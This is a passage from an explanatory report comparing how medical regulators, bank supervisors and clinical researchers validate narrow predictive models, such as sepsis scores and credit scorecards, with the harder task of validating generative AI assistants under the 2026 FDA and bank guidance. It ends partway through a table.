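# Why validation rules built for narrow predictive models strain when applied to general purpose AI models

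## Predictive models, general purpose models and the rules for validating them

Validating a model means gathering evidence that it performs well enough for a stated use and finding where it does not. A hospital that adopts a computer score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs to know how many septic patients the score will miss and how often it will raise a false alarm. A bank that scores loan applicants needs to know whether people with low scores default more often than people with high ones. Medical device regulators, bank supervisors and clinical researchers each have procedures for answering such questions before anyone relies on a model. Those procedures were developed for models that do one job. Hospitals and banks now also use generative AI systems, which write text on request and can do many jobs, and the older procedures fit them poorly.

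### One task or many

A narrow predictive model produces one kind of output from one defined kind of input. A sepsis score takes a fixed list of measurements, such as temperature, heart rate and white blood cell count, and returns a probability. A credit scorecard takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a point score. A narrow model can still be complex, like a neural network with millions of parameters that takes one type of image, a chest X-ray, and produces one type of output, marks on suspected tumours.

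A general purpose model accepts open-ended input and can do many tasks that nobody specifically built it for. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the main example. Many of them are also foundation models, meaning other firms build products on them, often without access to the training data or the models' internals.

A tester can list the fields of a ten-field scorecard and a plausible range for each, but a language model accepts any text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A message of 100 tokens could take any of 100,000^100 forms, which is 10^500. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber what a tester could work through.

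The outputs differ as much. A predictive model for sepsis produces one number, a probability, and a hospital can set a threshold above which it calls a doctor. A general purpose model may write a 150-word reply that contains six statements of fact and a piece of advice, all in a particular tone. Five of the statements may be right and the sixth wrong, and the reply may omit something more important than all six.

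The developer of a narrow model fixes its task during training by choosing the outcome it will predict. With a general purpose model, the user sets the task when typing the request. The same model can summarise a discharge letter, translate it and suggest a dose, and a hospital with good evidence about the summaries still knows little about the doses it suggests.

Language models also differ from scorecards in that they can give different answers to the same question. A finished scorecard is a fixed formula, so an applicant with the same details gets the same score every time. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Operators can switch off the random draw, but a small change in the question's wording may still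 change the answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has noted that some products give "variable outputs for the same inputs" by design. One test run per question therefore proves little. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer to a particular message in 2% of runs, a single run will miss the fault 98% of the time, and 100 runs will all miss it about 13% of the time (0.98^100).

### Who validates, and under what rules

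The FDA regulates software as a medical device (SaMD), which is software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a hardware device. By statute, the agency can regulate only software that meets the legal definition of a device. Congress has excluded several kinds of software from that definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). These include tools for the administrative support of a health care facility, and some tools that give recommendations to clinicians, provided among other things that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. For software that is still covered, the manufacturer must supply the evidence, and the route depends on risk. Most AI devices carry moderate risk and go through 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent"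 to one already legally on the market. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can go through a De Novo request. Devices in the highest risk class need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. The FDA reports that it has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. These routes are set by law, but the agency's guidance on what evidence to submit is not binding.

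US banks validate their own models, and federal supervisors examine how well they do it. Model risk management is a bank's system for developing, validating, monitoring and governing the models it uses for tasks such as underwriting loans, valuing assets and working out how much capital to hold. For fifteen years the central text was the *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve letter number. The Federal Reserve issued it on 4 April 2011 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. The guidance defined a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". Inputs could rest on expert judgement, "provided that the output is quantitative in nature". SR 11-7 was guidance, not regulation,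 but the Federal Reserve told all the banks it supervised to keep their policies consistent with the "supervisory expectations" in it.

Clinical researchers validate prediction models, which estimate whether a patient has a condition now or will suffer some outcome later. The models may come from a university team, a hospital or a company. Researchers put particular weight on external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or periods that played no part in building it, because a model can work well at the hospital where it was developed and fail at another. No statute requires this validation. The pressure to do it comes from journal editors and reviewers, from reporting checklists such as TRIPOD, which methodologists published in 2015 and updated for machine learning in 2024, and from hospitals that ask to see validation studies before they buy a model. Manufacturers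 can also include these studies in FDA submissions.

### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three bank agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. In its covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve wrote that it expected the new text to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the phrase "quantitative estimates", limits the definition of a model to "complex" methods, and leaves generative AI out of scope.

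The agencies also lowered the legal risk to banks by stating that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds a qualifier, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. This matches a footnote in the guidance, in which the agencies keep the power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. A supervisor can therefore still act against a bank that validates badly, but it would have to cite the unsafe practice rather than a departure from the guidance.

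On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative systems, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the federal government's new name for AI in general and does not indicate how capable the systems are. The law firm Morrison Foerster advised clients in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no new regulatory expectations or enforceable standards, although it shows what examiners may look at.

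In medicine, the new document is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. The agency's earlier work on AI had dealt largely with predictive or adaptive machine learning, according to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) by the US law firm Hall Render. The FDA announced the discussion paper as a request for views on topics including competency assessment, which means judging a system by a sample of the abilities its role requires, much as medical schools examine doctors. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency wrote that it does not propose or implement any policy change. The FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper discusses. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency received more than 500, according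 to *GenAI*, a news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

Anyone validating a generative product in December 2026 therefore works with rules written for narrow models, plus two recent non-binding documents about generative systems.

### Two invented products

Two invented products serve as examples. The first, a hospital assistant, drafts replies to messages that patients send through the hospital's website. It bases each draft on the message and the patient's record, and a nurse edits the draft and sends it. One patient wants to move an appointment. Another asks about parking and mentions in passing that her chest has felt tight since she changed tablets. The company that sells the assistant built it on a foundation model rented from an AI developer.

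It is unclear whether the FDA regulates this product. Moving an appointment looks like administrative support, which Congress excluded from FDA regulation, but a draft that tells the second patient to wait a week seems much more likely to serve a medical purpose. Clinical decision support is also excluded if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that the nurse can review the basis for each draft. The seller might argue that she can, but that argument depends on whether the assistant gives her anything to review besides the draft.

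The bank assistant drafts credit memos, which loan officers put before the bank's credit committee. A credit memo describes the borrower, analyses the accounts, lists the risks and recommends a decision. The assistant uses the borrower's accounts, the bank's correspondence with the borrower and some notes on the industry to write several pages, which the officer corrects and signs. It also runs on an outside developer's foundation model. Its memos contain figures but are mostly prose, so even under the 2011 definition a bank could have argued that the assistant was not a model. The agencies had partly foreseen such arguments and wrote in a 2011 footnote that qualitative approaches outside the definition "should also be subject to a rigorous control process", but they did not describe the process.

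Each institution runs a narrow model as well. The hospital has its sepsis score and the bank has its scorecard.

### Five assumptions behind the existing rules

The existing procedures depend on five assumptions, none of which holds perfectly even for a narrow model. For example, patient populations shift, and vendors keep their formulas secret. The rules make some allowance for this. Bank supervisors have guidance on vendor models, and the FDA can approve certain planned changes to a device in advance. Still, each assumption is usually close enough to the truth for the procedures to work on a sepsis score or a scorecard.

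*The developer can state the use.* In the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), attached to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked for "a clear statement of purpose" at the start of development. A 510(k) submission likewise compares the intended use of the new device with that of the old one, including the purpose, users, patients and setting. "Estimate the probability that an adult on a general ward will develop sepsis in the next six hours" is a complete statement of use, but "Draft replies to patient messages" is not, because the task depends mostly on what people write in their messages.

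*The tester can sample the inputs.* The Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to note where development data do not represent their own portfolio, to test a model over a range of input values, and to try extreme values to find the boundaries within which it works. A bank can draw 5,000 past applicants and treat them, with some care, as representative of next year's applicants. But the next borrower's papers for the memo assistant may include a court judgment, a scanned ledger or accounts in another language. It is also hard to say what would count as an extreme value for a document such as a letter.

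*The tester can score the outputs.* Banks do this through outcomes analysis, which the Federal Reserve described in 2011 as comparing model outputs with actual outcomes. A bank can check whether a borrower repaid the loan. Doctors may disagree about borderline cases of sepsis, but they agree on most, so a hospital can count how often its model was right. But two experienced nurses could write quite different good replies to the woman with the tight chest, and nothing that happens to her later will show which was better.

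*The validator can inspect the design.* Bank supervisors call this part of the work conceptual soundness. The reviewer looks at how the developer built the model and at the evidence for the chosen methods and variables. On a scorecard, the reviewer can ask why each variable is there, but a language model has no such list of variables. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accepted that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology from the bank. With the two assistants, even the company selling the product may never have seen the foundation model's training data.

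*The product stays the same.* According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. A bank decides when to change its own scorecard. But the FDA has observed that generative products often rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often", and whoever changes the model may be neither the hospital nor the company that sold it the assistant. If the AI developer replaces the model behind the hospital assistant in March, the hospital's January test results apply to a version its nurses no longer use.

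## How a narrow model is validated, step by step

The hospital's sepsis score and the bank's scorecard go through different procedures, but much of the work is the same. Staff write down what the model is for, check how the developer built it, and then compare its predictions with what happened to patients or borrowers.

### Medical software

In 2017 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, agreed on a method for clinically evaluating medical software. The FDA published the US edition, *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017), that December.

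The manufacturer begins with a definition statement, which covers the software's medical purpose (to treat, to diagnose, to drive a clinical decision or only to inform one), the seriousness of the patient's condition, and the software's core function. Purpose and seriousness together place the software in one of four risk categories. A sepsis score that prompts a doctor to start tests would probably count as driving decisions in a critical condition, which is category III, the second highest. The forum puts more weight on independent review for software of that kind, by someone who had no significant part in developing it and has nothing to gain from it.

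The evaluation itself has three parts.

To establish a *valid clinical association*, the manufacturer shows that the software's output has a sound link to the condition it targets. For a sepsis score, most of the evidence would come from published studies and professional guidelines on fever, fast pulse and abnormal white cell counts. If the link is new, the manufacturer has to produce evidence for it by reanalysing existing data or running a trial. The forum's example is software that combines mood or pollen counts with gait and blood pressure to detect an early decline in health.

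In *analytical validation*, the manufacturer shows that the software turns input data into the intended output accurately and repeatably. A tester might feed in 500 patient records with known correct scores, check that the software returns those scores, and run the records again. They might then try records with a missing white cell count, or with temperatures in Fahrenheit where the software expects Celsius.

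*Clinical validation.* The manufacturer tests the software for its intended use on the patients it is designed for, and shows that its users get results that matter for those patients' health. Most of the measures the forum lists are statistics on right and wrong classifications. The manufacturer can use data from earlier studies of the same intended use. If those studies covered a different use, the manufacturer must justify the extrapolation or collect new data.

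All three parts assume a fixed task. The first concerns a single "targeted clinical condition", but the hospital assistant's drafts may deal with chest pain, a rash and a parking permit in one morning. Its seller would have to establish the association separately for each medical subject. Analytical validation assumes that someone can specify the right output before the test. Clinical validation assumes a target population, which the seller could describe well enough as adults registered with the hospital. But the test needs a sample of their messages, and the tester cannot tell from the patients' ages and diagnoses what they will write about.

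The FDA never required the three-part evaluation for approval. In the preface to its guidance, the agency wrote that the document did not change what manufacturers had to submit. The FDA withdrew the guidance on 7 January 2026, according to *FDA Updates Broaden Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software Devices Under Enforcement* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Fitzgerald, who writes for the device consultancy Emergo by UL, found the withdrawal "a bit perplexing" but saw no significant gap, because other FDA guidance covers clinical data for devices in general. Manufacturers can still use the three parts to organise their evidence.

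Most AI devices must pass the 510(k) comparison with an earlier device, called the predicate. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is also the same, the two are substantially equivalent. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one, and the difference must not raise "different questions" of safety and effectiveness. The Act requires clinical data only where the FDA considers them necessary.

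The maker of a new sepsis score could name an earlier sepsis score as the predicate, compare the two on similar patients, and argue that the new one finds as many cases with no more false alarms. This works because both scores have the same purpose. The seller of the hospital assistant would struggle to find a predicate. An older product that sorts patients' messages by urgency shares one function with the assistant, but only the assistant can recommend a wrong dose.

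### Banks

The validator at the bank is normally someone who neither built nor uses the scorecard. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC named three core elements of validation: evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

To check conceptual soundness, the validator reads the developer's documentation and then, where the model allows it, runs a sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly and checking that the output moves about as much as expected. If an extra $500 of annual income takes 40 points off an applicant's score, something is wrong. The validator also changes several inputs at once, because income and debt may interact in a way that single changes would miss.

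Sensitivity analysis assumes that small changes in input should have small effects. That holds for most fields on a scorecard but not for language. Adding "not" to "the borrower has defaulted" should change the credit memo completely. The memo should stay much the same if an accountant's entire letter is reworded without any change in substance. A validator can test such pairs, but must decide for each one how much change to expect.

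Outcomes analysis can take several forms. Suppose the developer built the scorecard on 2022 loans to predict default within twelve months. The developer can hold back a fifth of those loans and test the scorecard on them, which is out-of-sample testing. Testing on 2023 loans is out-of-time testing. Back-testing, as the agencies defined it in 2011, compares forecasts with actual outcomes over a period not used in development, at intervals that match the forecast horizon. With a twelve-month horizon, the bank has to wait a year for each round of results, so the agencies also asked for "early warning" measures that start soon after launch, such as the share of borrowers who miss one of their first payments.

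The bank then needs to decide whether a gap between predicted and actual defaults is due to chance. If the scorecard gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 3% probability of default, the bank should expect 60 defaults. The standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 7.6, so the count should fall between 45 and 75 roughly 95% of the time. The bank should investigate a count of 90. This calculation treats defaults as independent, but in a recession many borrowers default together.

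Ongoing monitoring includes checks that data still reach the model correctly and comparisons with other models, such as a credit bureau's. The agencies also asked banks to track overrides, cases where staff ignore or reverse the model's output. They treated a high rate of overrides as a sign that the model may need revision. This measure is hard to apply to the bank's memo assistant, because the loan officer is supposed to correct every draft. The bank would have to separate corrections of style from corrections of substance before it could learn anything from the rate.

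In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies loosened much of the detail but kept the same three components, along with the clear statement of purpose and the principle of "effective challenge". Effective challenge means criticism by informed people with enough independence and standing to bring about changes.

| Subject | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
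| Periodic review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Use before validation | Only with documented reasons and other controls | Possible for an urgent business need, with attention to limits and controls |
| Who validates | Generally people with no role in development or use | Rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Review of design | Theory, data and choice of variables, with sensitivity analysis where appropriate | Theory for some models; interpretability measures or comparison with other models for others; no mention of sensitivity analysis |
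| Held-out data | Part of development, and no substitute for back-testing | Testing "may include" out-of-sample and out-of-time tests |
| Back-testing | Named as part of the third core element | One option among several |

The change to design review helps banks that use machine learning. Even when nobody can write down a model's theory, a bank can use interpretability measures to estimate which inputs drove a given output. The change to back-testing is more doubtful because a bank may now count tests from the development stage as outcomes analysis, and those tests are weaker evidence of how the model will perform once the economy changes.

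The agencies did not loosen the comparison itself, which is still between model outputs and "corresponding real-world outcomes". In a credit memo, the recommendation comes closest to having such an outcome, but the bank learns whether the borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Scorecards have the same limitation. No later event corresponds to the memo's account of the borrower's industry or its list of risks. Under a footnote, each bank's own risk management determines the controls for tools outside the guidance, including generative AI.

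### Clinical research

*Point of View on Outcome Prediction Models in Post-Stroke Motor Recovery* recommends a development study, then a validation study, then an impact study for a clinical prediction model. Validation has an internal and an external part.

In the development study, a team might take the records of 20,000 past patients, choose the predictors and fit a model. Testing the model on the same 20,000 patients overstates its performance, because it has partly fitted chance patterns in their data. The original 2015 TRIPOD statement, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, notes that the problem is worse when the data contain few outcome events relative to the number of candidate predictors.

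Internal validation estimates how much of the performance is flattery. The usual technique is bootstrapping. The team draws 20,000 records at random from the original 20,000, putting each back before drawing the next, so that some patients appear twice and others not at all. It builds a new model on this sample and measures the performance both on the sample and on the original data. It repeats this several hundred times and applies a correction:

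corrected performance = apparent performance − average of (performance on the sample − performance on the original data)

If the first model appeared to score 0.85 and the average drop is 0.04, the corrected figure is 0.81.

External validation comes next. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call it an "important but often neglected" part of the research. In a companion article, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) also cover internal-external validation, a method between internal and external validation. For example, a team with data from ten hospitals builds the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats the process until it has tested on each hospital once.

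An impact study tests whether patients do better when clinicians have access to the model. In the strongest design, researchers randomly assign wards or patients to care with or without it. An accurate model can still make no difference, for example if its warnings arrive after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. Few teams run impact studies. In stroke recovery, for example, most published models come from development studies, and there are few validation studies and even fewer impact studies.

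*TRIPOD+AI statement*, by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), sets out how researchers should report all this. Its 27-item checklist replaces the 2015 one and applies whether the team used regression or machine learning. The checklist sets no pass mark but is meant to help readers judge a study. Readers often cannot do so now, because many studies use poor methods and leave out details, as reviews of the field keep finding. Collins, Moons and colleagues write, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and prefer the word "evaluation". A study supports a claim about certain patients at a certain time, so the next hospital has to check the model again.

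The checklist's definitions assume a narrow model. An "outcome" is the diagnostic or prognostic event that the model predicts. Evaluation data should represent the population in whom clinicians will use the model, and no participant should appear in both the training and evaluation data. A university team that built its own sepsis score can guarantee this separation. The seller of the hospital assistant usually cannot, because it does not know what text the AI developer used for training. If it tests the assistant on published example messages, the training text may have included those messages and good answers to them.

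### Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and calibration

The best-known external validation of a sepsis score supplies numbers for a worked example. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Their published figures give this table:

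| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Three measures come straight from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of septic patients for whom the model raised an alert: 843 / 2,552 = 33%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it raised none: 29,775 / 35,903 = 83%.
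- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right: 843 / 6,971 = 12%.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common sepsis is. At Michigan, sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays. If another hospital had a rate of 2%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 200 of every 10,000 stays would involve sepsis and the model would catch 66 of them. It would also raise about 1,673 false alarms among the other 9,800 stays. Fewer than 4% of alerts would be correct, compared with 12% at Michigan, even though the model was the same. A test set therefore has to match the input distribution, meaning how often each kind of case occurs where the hospital will use the model.

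Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases and raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore also report discrimination, which is how well the scores separate patients with the outcome from patients without it, across all thresholds. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen septic patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis, with ties counting half:

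AUROC = P(septic score > non-septic score) + ½ P(septic score = non-septic score)

If two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 6, 3 and 1, there are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis and one without. The 9 is higher than all three scores in the other group and the 4 is higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0. At Michigan, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.63.

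Calibration is a different property. A model is well calibrated if the outcome occurs as often as the model predicts:

P(outcome occurs | predicted probability = p) = p, for every p

If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should develop sepsis. Researchers check this by plotting predicted against observed risk. A model can have good discrimination and poor calibration. If a programmer mistakenly halved all of a well-calibrated model's predictions, the patients' order and the AUROC would not change, but the predicted risks would be too low. A bank that set interest rates using default risks halved in this way would lose money.

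### What happened to the Epic model

Wong, Otles and colleagues concluded that the Epic model had poor discrimination and calibration, and that its AUROC was much lower than the developer had reported. They also looked for cases in which an alert could have changed treatment. Of the 2,552 septic patients, the model flagged 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

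Part of the gap between the model's performance where it was built and its performance elsewhere came from how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a study author said that Epic was not wrong in its analysis. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the Michigan researchers thought too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

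Other studies are better evidence that the setting matters. In one, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several external validations. Time also mattered, as sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when covid-19 arrived, even though patient numbers had fallen, according to Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

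Epic released a second version in 2022. The first was a form of regression and used antibiotic orders among its predictors, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. The second adds up the results of many small decision trees, and each hospital system can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites.

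This is a clear improvement, but results still varied widely between sites. To catch 60% of cases, the MetroHealth system in Cleveland needed a threshold of 35 and the University of Michigan needed 14. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The researchers also left out patients who became septic within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the score at that point. These patients made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. The study did not test whether the new version saves lives.

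The definition of sepsis still changes the result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, so clinicians never saw the scores. On the same 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions the researchers used. The 0.89 was for the definition the hospital group had used to train the model. That figure fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent performance therefore came from patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

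Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Which problems are new with general purpose models

Different patients, a different definition of the outcome or a pandemic can cause problems for any predictive model, as they did for the Epic model. These problems have nothing to do with generative AI, and a hospital can deal with them by repeating the same procedure with its own data. It can choose a definition of sepsis, fill in the four cells of the table, tune the model and reset the threshold. The work is expensive and many hospitals skip it, but they know which steps it involves.

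Narrow models can be opaque too. Collins, Moons and colleagues note that machine learning models often do not reduce to a simple equation, and that readers sometimes cannot tell which predictors a model uses. Epic's model is also proprietary, but outside researchers could still measure its performance because hospital records contained both the scores and the diagnoses. A language model is far harder to inspect than a set of decision trees, but this is a difference of degree.

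With the hospital assistant, the difficulty starts at the table. Researchers could collect 38,455 drafts, but they could not fill in the table's four cells until someone decided what counts as a correct draft. They could do this for a single function. For example, they could take messages that nurses had judged urgent, calculate the share of drafts that told the patient to seek care at once, and call that the assistant's sensitivity to urgent messages. The older methods work well enough for that function, but the result would not measure the accuracy of the assistant's answers on drug interactions or the many other subjects patients write about.

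The assistant also lacks a threshold. A hospital with too many false sepsis alarms can raise the threshold and use past data to estimate how many more cases the model will miss. If the assistant sends too many patients to the emergency department, the seller can rewrite its standing instructions to make it less cautious. The new instructions may change its replies about medication or test results, so the seller has to test those again.

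Users can also change the task without telling anyone. In 2011 the bank agencies expected monitoring to verify "any extension of the model beyond its original scope". A bank that wants to use its consumer scorecard for small businesses must decide to do so and set up a new process, and the validator is likely to hear about it. But a loan officer can extend the memo assistant by adding one sentence that asks it to estimate the borrower's probability of default. The assistant will probably give a figure that nobody at the bank has back-tested.

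## Stating the intended use and deciding how much evidence it needs

A loan officer who asks the memo assistant for a probability of default is using it in a way that nobody at the bank wrote down. The validator had no reason to test that use, because validators base their tests on the stated use. The sepsis score's stated use is to predict sepsis in adults on a general ward over the next six hours, so the hospital knows which records to collect and how far ahead to look. To use the score for children, the hospital would need different records and different normal ranges for pulse and white cell count.

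The pass mark depends on the stated use too. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that a device maker should derive its acceptance criteria from design inputs, the written requirements a product has to meet. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative devices contains nothing on how to write those requirements for a product with varied outputs. Lenz thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing. For example, the seller of the hospital assistant cannot set a target of 95% acceptable drafts until someone has said what a draft is supposed to achieve.

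For medical products in the US, the intended use also has legal effects. The FDA looks at it to decide whether a product is a device, which risk class it belongs in and what evidence the manufacturer must supply.

### Products that go beyond their stated use

Federal regulations define intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from their statements, the product's design and how they distribute it, so the label alone does not determine the intended use.

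The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), written for the agency's advisory committee on digital health, includes an example of how a generative product can go beyond the use stated on its label. The example is a phone app for people who take herbal remedies. The user enters a herb and a drug, and the app reports whether the medical literature records an interaction and of what type. The FDA generally chooses not to enforce device requirements against apps like this because the risk is low. If the developer rebuilt the app on a generative model and kept the same label, the new version might find an interaction and direct the user to a different herb and drug, which amounts to recommending treatment. It might also invent an interaction or wrongly report that none exists.

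The other example is a tool that summarises a patient's visit to the doctor. If the model adds a diagnosis that nobody raised during the visit, the tool is diagnosing rather than summarising.

A narrow model's errors stay within its task. A sepsis score that returns 40% when it should return 4% has still estimated the risk of sepsis, and the error will appear in the hospital's usual table of hits and misses. An invented diagnosis of diabetes in an AI-generated summary is easier to miss, because a tester who checks only whether the summary covers everything the doctor said could still give it full marks. Testers of generative products therefore need to look for outputs outside the stated use as well as poor performance within it.

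A manufacturer could reply that an invented diagnosis is a defect, like a thermometer reading two degrees high, and not evidence of intent. This seems right for a rare fault. It is less convincing if the manufacturer knows that one summary in fifty contains a new diagnosis and sells the product anyway, since the regulations let the FDA consider design and circumstances. The agency did not distinguish between the two cases. It wrote that poorly controlled output makes it hard to determine the bounds of a product's intended use, and therefore its device status and risk class. Hall Render now advises companies to judge their products' status by realistic outputs and user interactions as well as by the companies' own claims.

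The FDA also asked manufacturers to consider whether generative AI is the right tool. The herb app is meant to give people access to known information, and a searchable database can do that without generating false information.

A generative product with a well-defined use may still fail to get 510(k) clearance, which depends on comparison with an earlier device. If the earlier device is not generative, the FDA thinks the new one is likely to raise "different questions" of safety and effectiveness, which would make the comparison fail. The agency has nonetheless cleared at least one such product, which combines a conversational front end with a fixed clinical protocol.

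### Whether a text generator counts as a "model"

Banks first had to decide whether their model rules applied to generated text at all. The 2011 guidance covered only methods that produce "quantitative estimates". In a letter to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for US retail banks, accepted that language models use quantitative methods to produce text but found it unclear whether the text itself was a quantitative estimate. Either reading is defensible, because a language model estimates a probability for every token, but the bank never sees those numbers and relies only on the finished text. The OCC had added to the doubt in a 2021 handbook by telling examiners that AI tools may fall within the guidance. The association said the uncertainty could lead banks to delay or avoid useful tools.

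In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies ended the dispute by explicitly excluding generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) from SR 26-2. In footnote 3, they described both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left the controls to each bank. Other kinds of AI remain within the guidance.

Suppose the bank estimates a borrower's probability of default with both a regression formula and a language model, and sends both quantitative estimates to the same credit committee. Because of the exclusion, the guidance applies to the regression but not to the language model, which is much harder to check. The agencies had a reason for the exclusion, since detailed guidance on a fast-moving technology may soon be out of date. But they sorted the tools by how they work, even though the risk to the bank comes from the decision that uses the estimate.

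American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment and that the agencies were right to remove it, but fairly criticizes them for putting nothing in its place. Banks may also get less relief from the change than they expect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the 2011 text was legally a rule even though the agencies called it guidance, and the writer expects examiners to keep asking questions.

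Other countries define a model differently. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority uses a definition close to the 2011 American one in its supervisory statement SS1/23, but includes qualitative outputs as well as quantitative ones. In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods in its Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. Under that guideline, a model only has to process input data into results. The memo assistant would probably count as a model under both the UK and Canadian definitions, so a bank with branches in New York, London and Toronto could find the same product classified differently across them. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore instead proposed separate guidelines for AI, including generative AI and agents. Financial institutions would rate each use by its impact, its complexity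 and how heavily they rely on it.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the American gap in November 2026 with its examiner framework on "Super Intelligence", meaning AI in general. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers the rest. The agency expects to update it regularly. It disclosed that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed and approved the content.

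Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks do not have to use the framework to assess themselves. A bank that expects an examination still has good reason to read it.

The first of the framework's sixteen components is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document six things before it deploys a system and again after any material change. The table fills in all six for the memo assistant, using invented entries, and adds a test for each.

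| What the bank may document | Entry for the memo assistant | What a validator could check |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is for | Drafting credit memos on business loans of up to $5 million | Quality of memos on past loans of that size |
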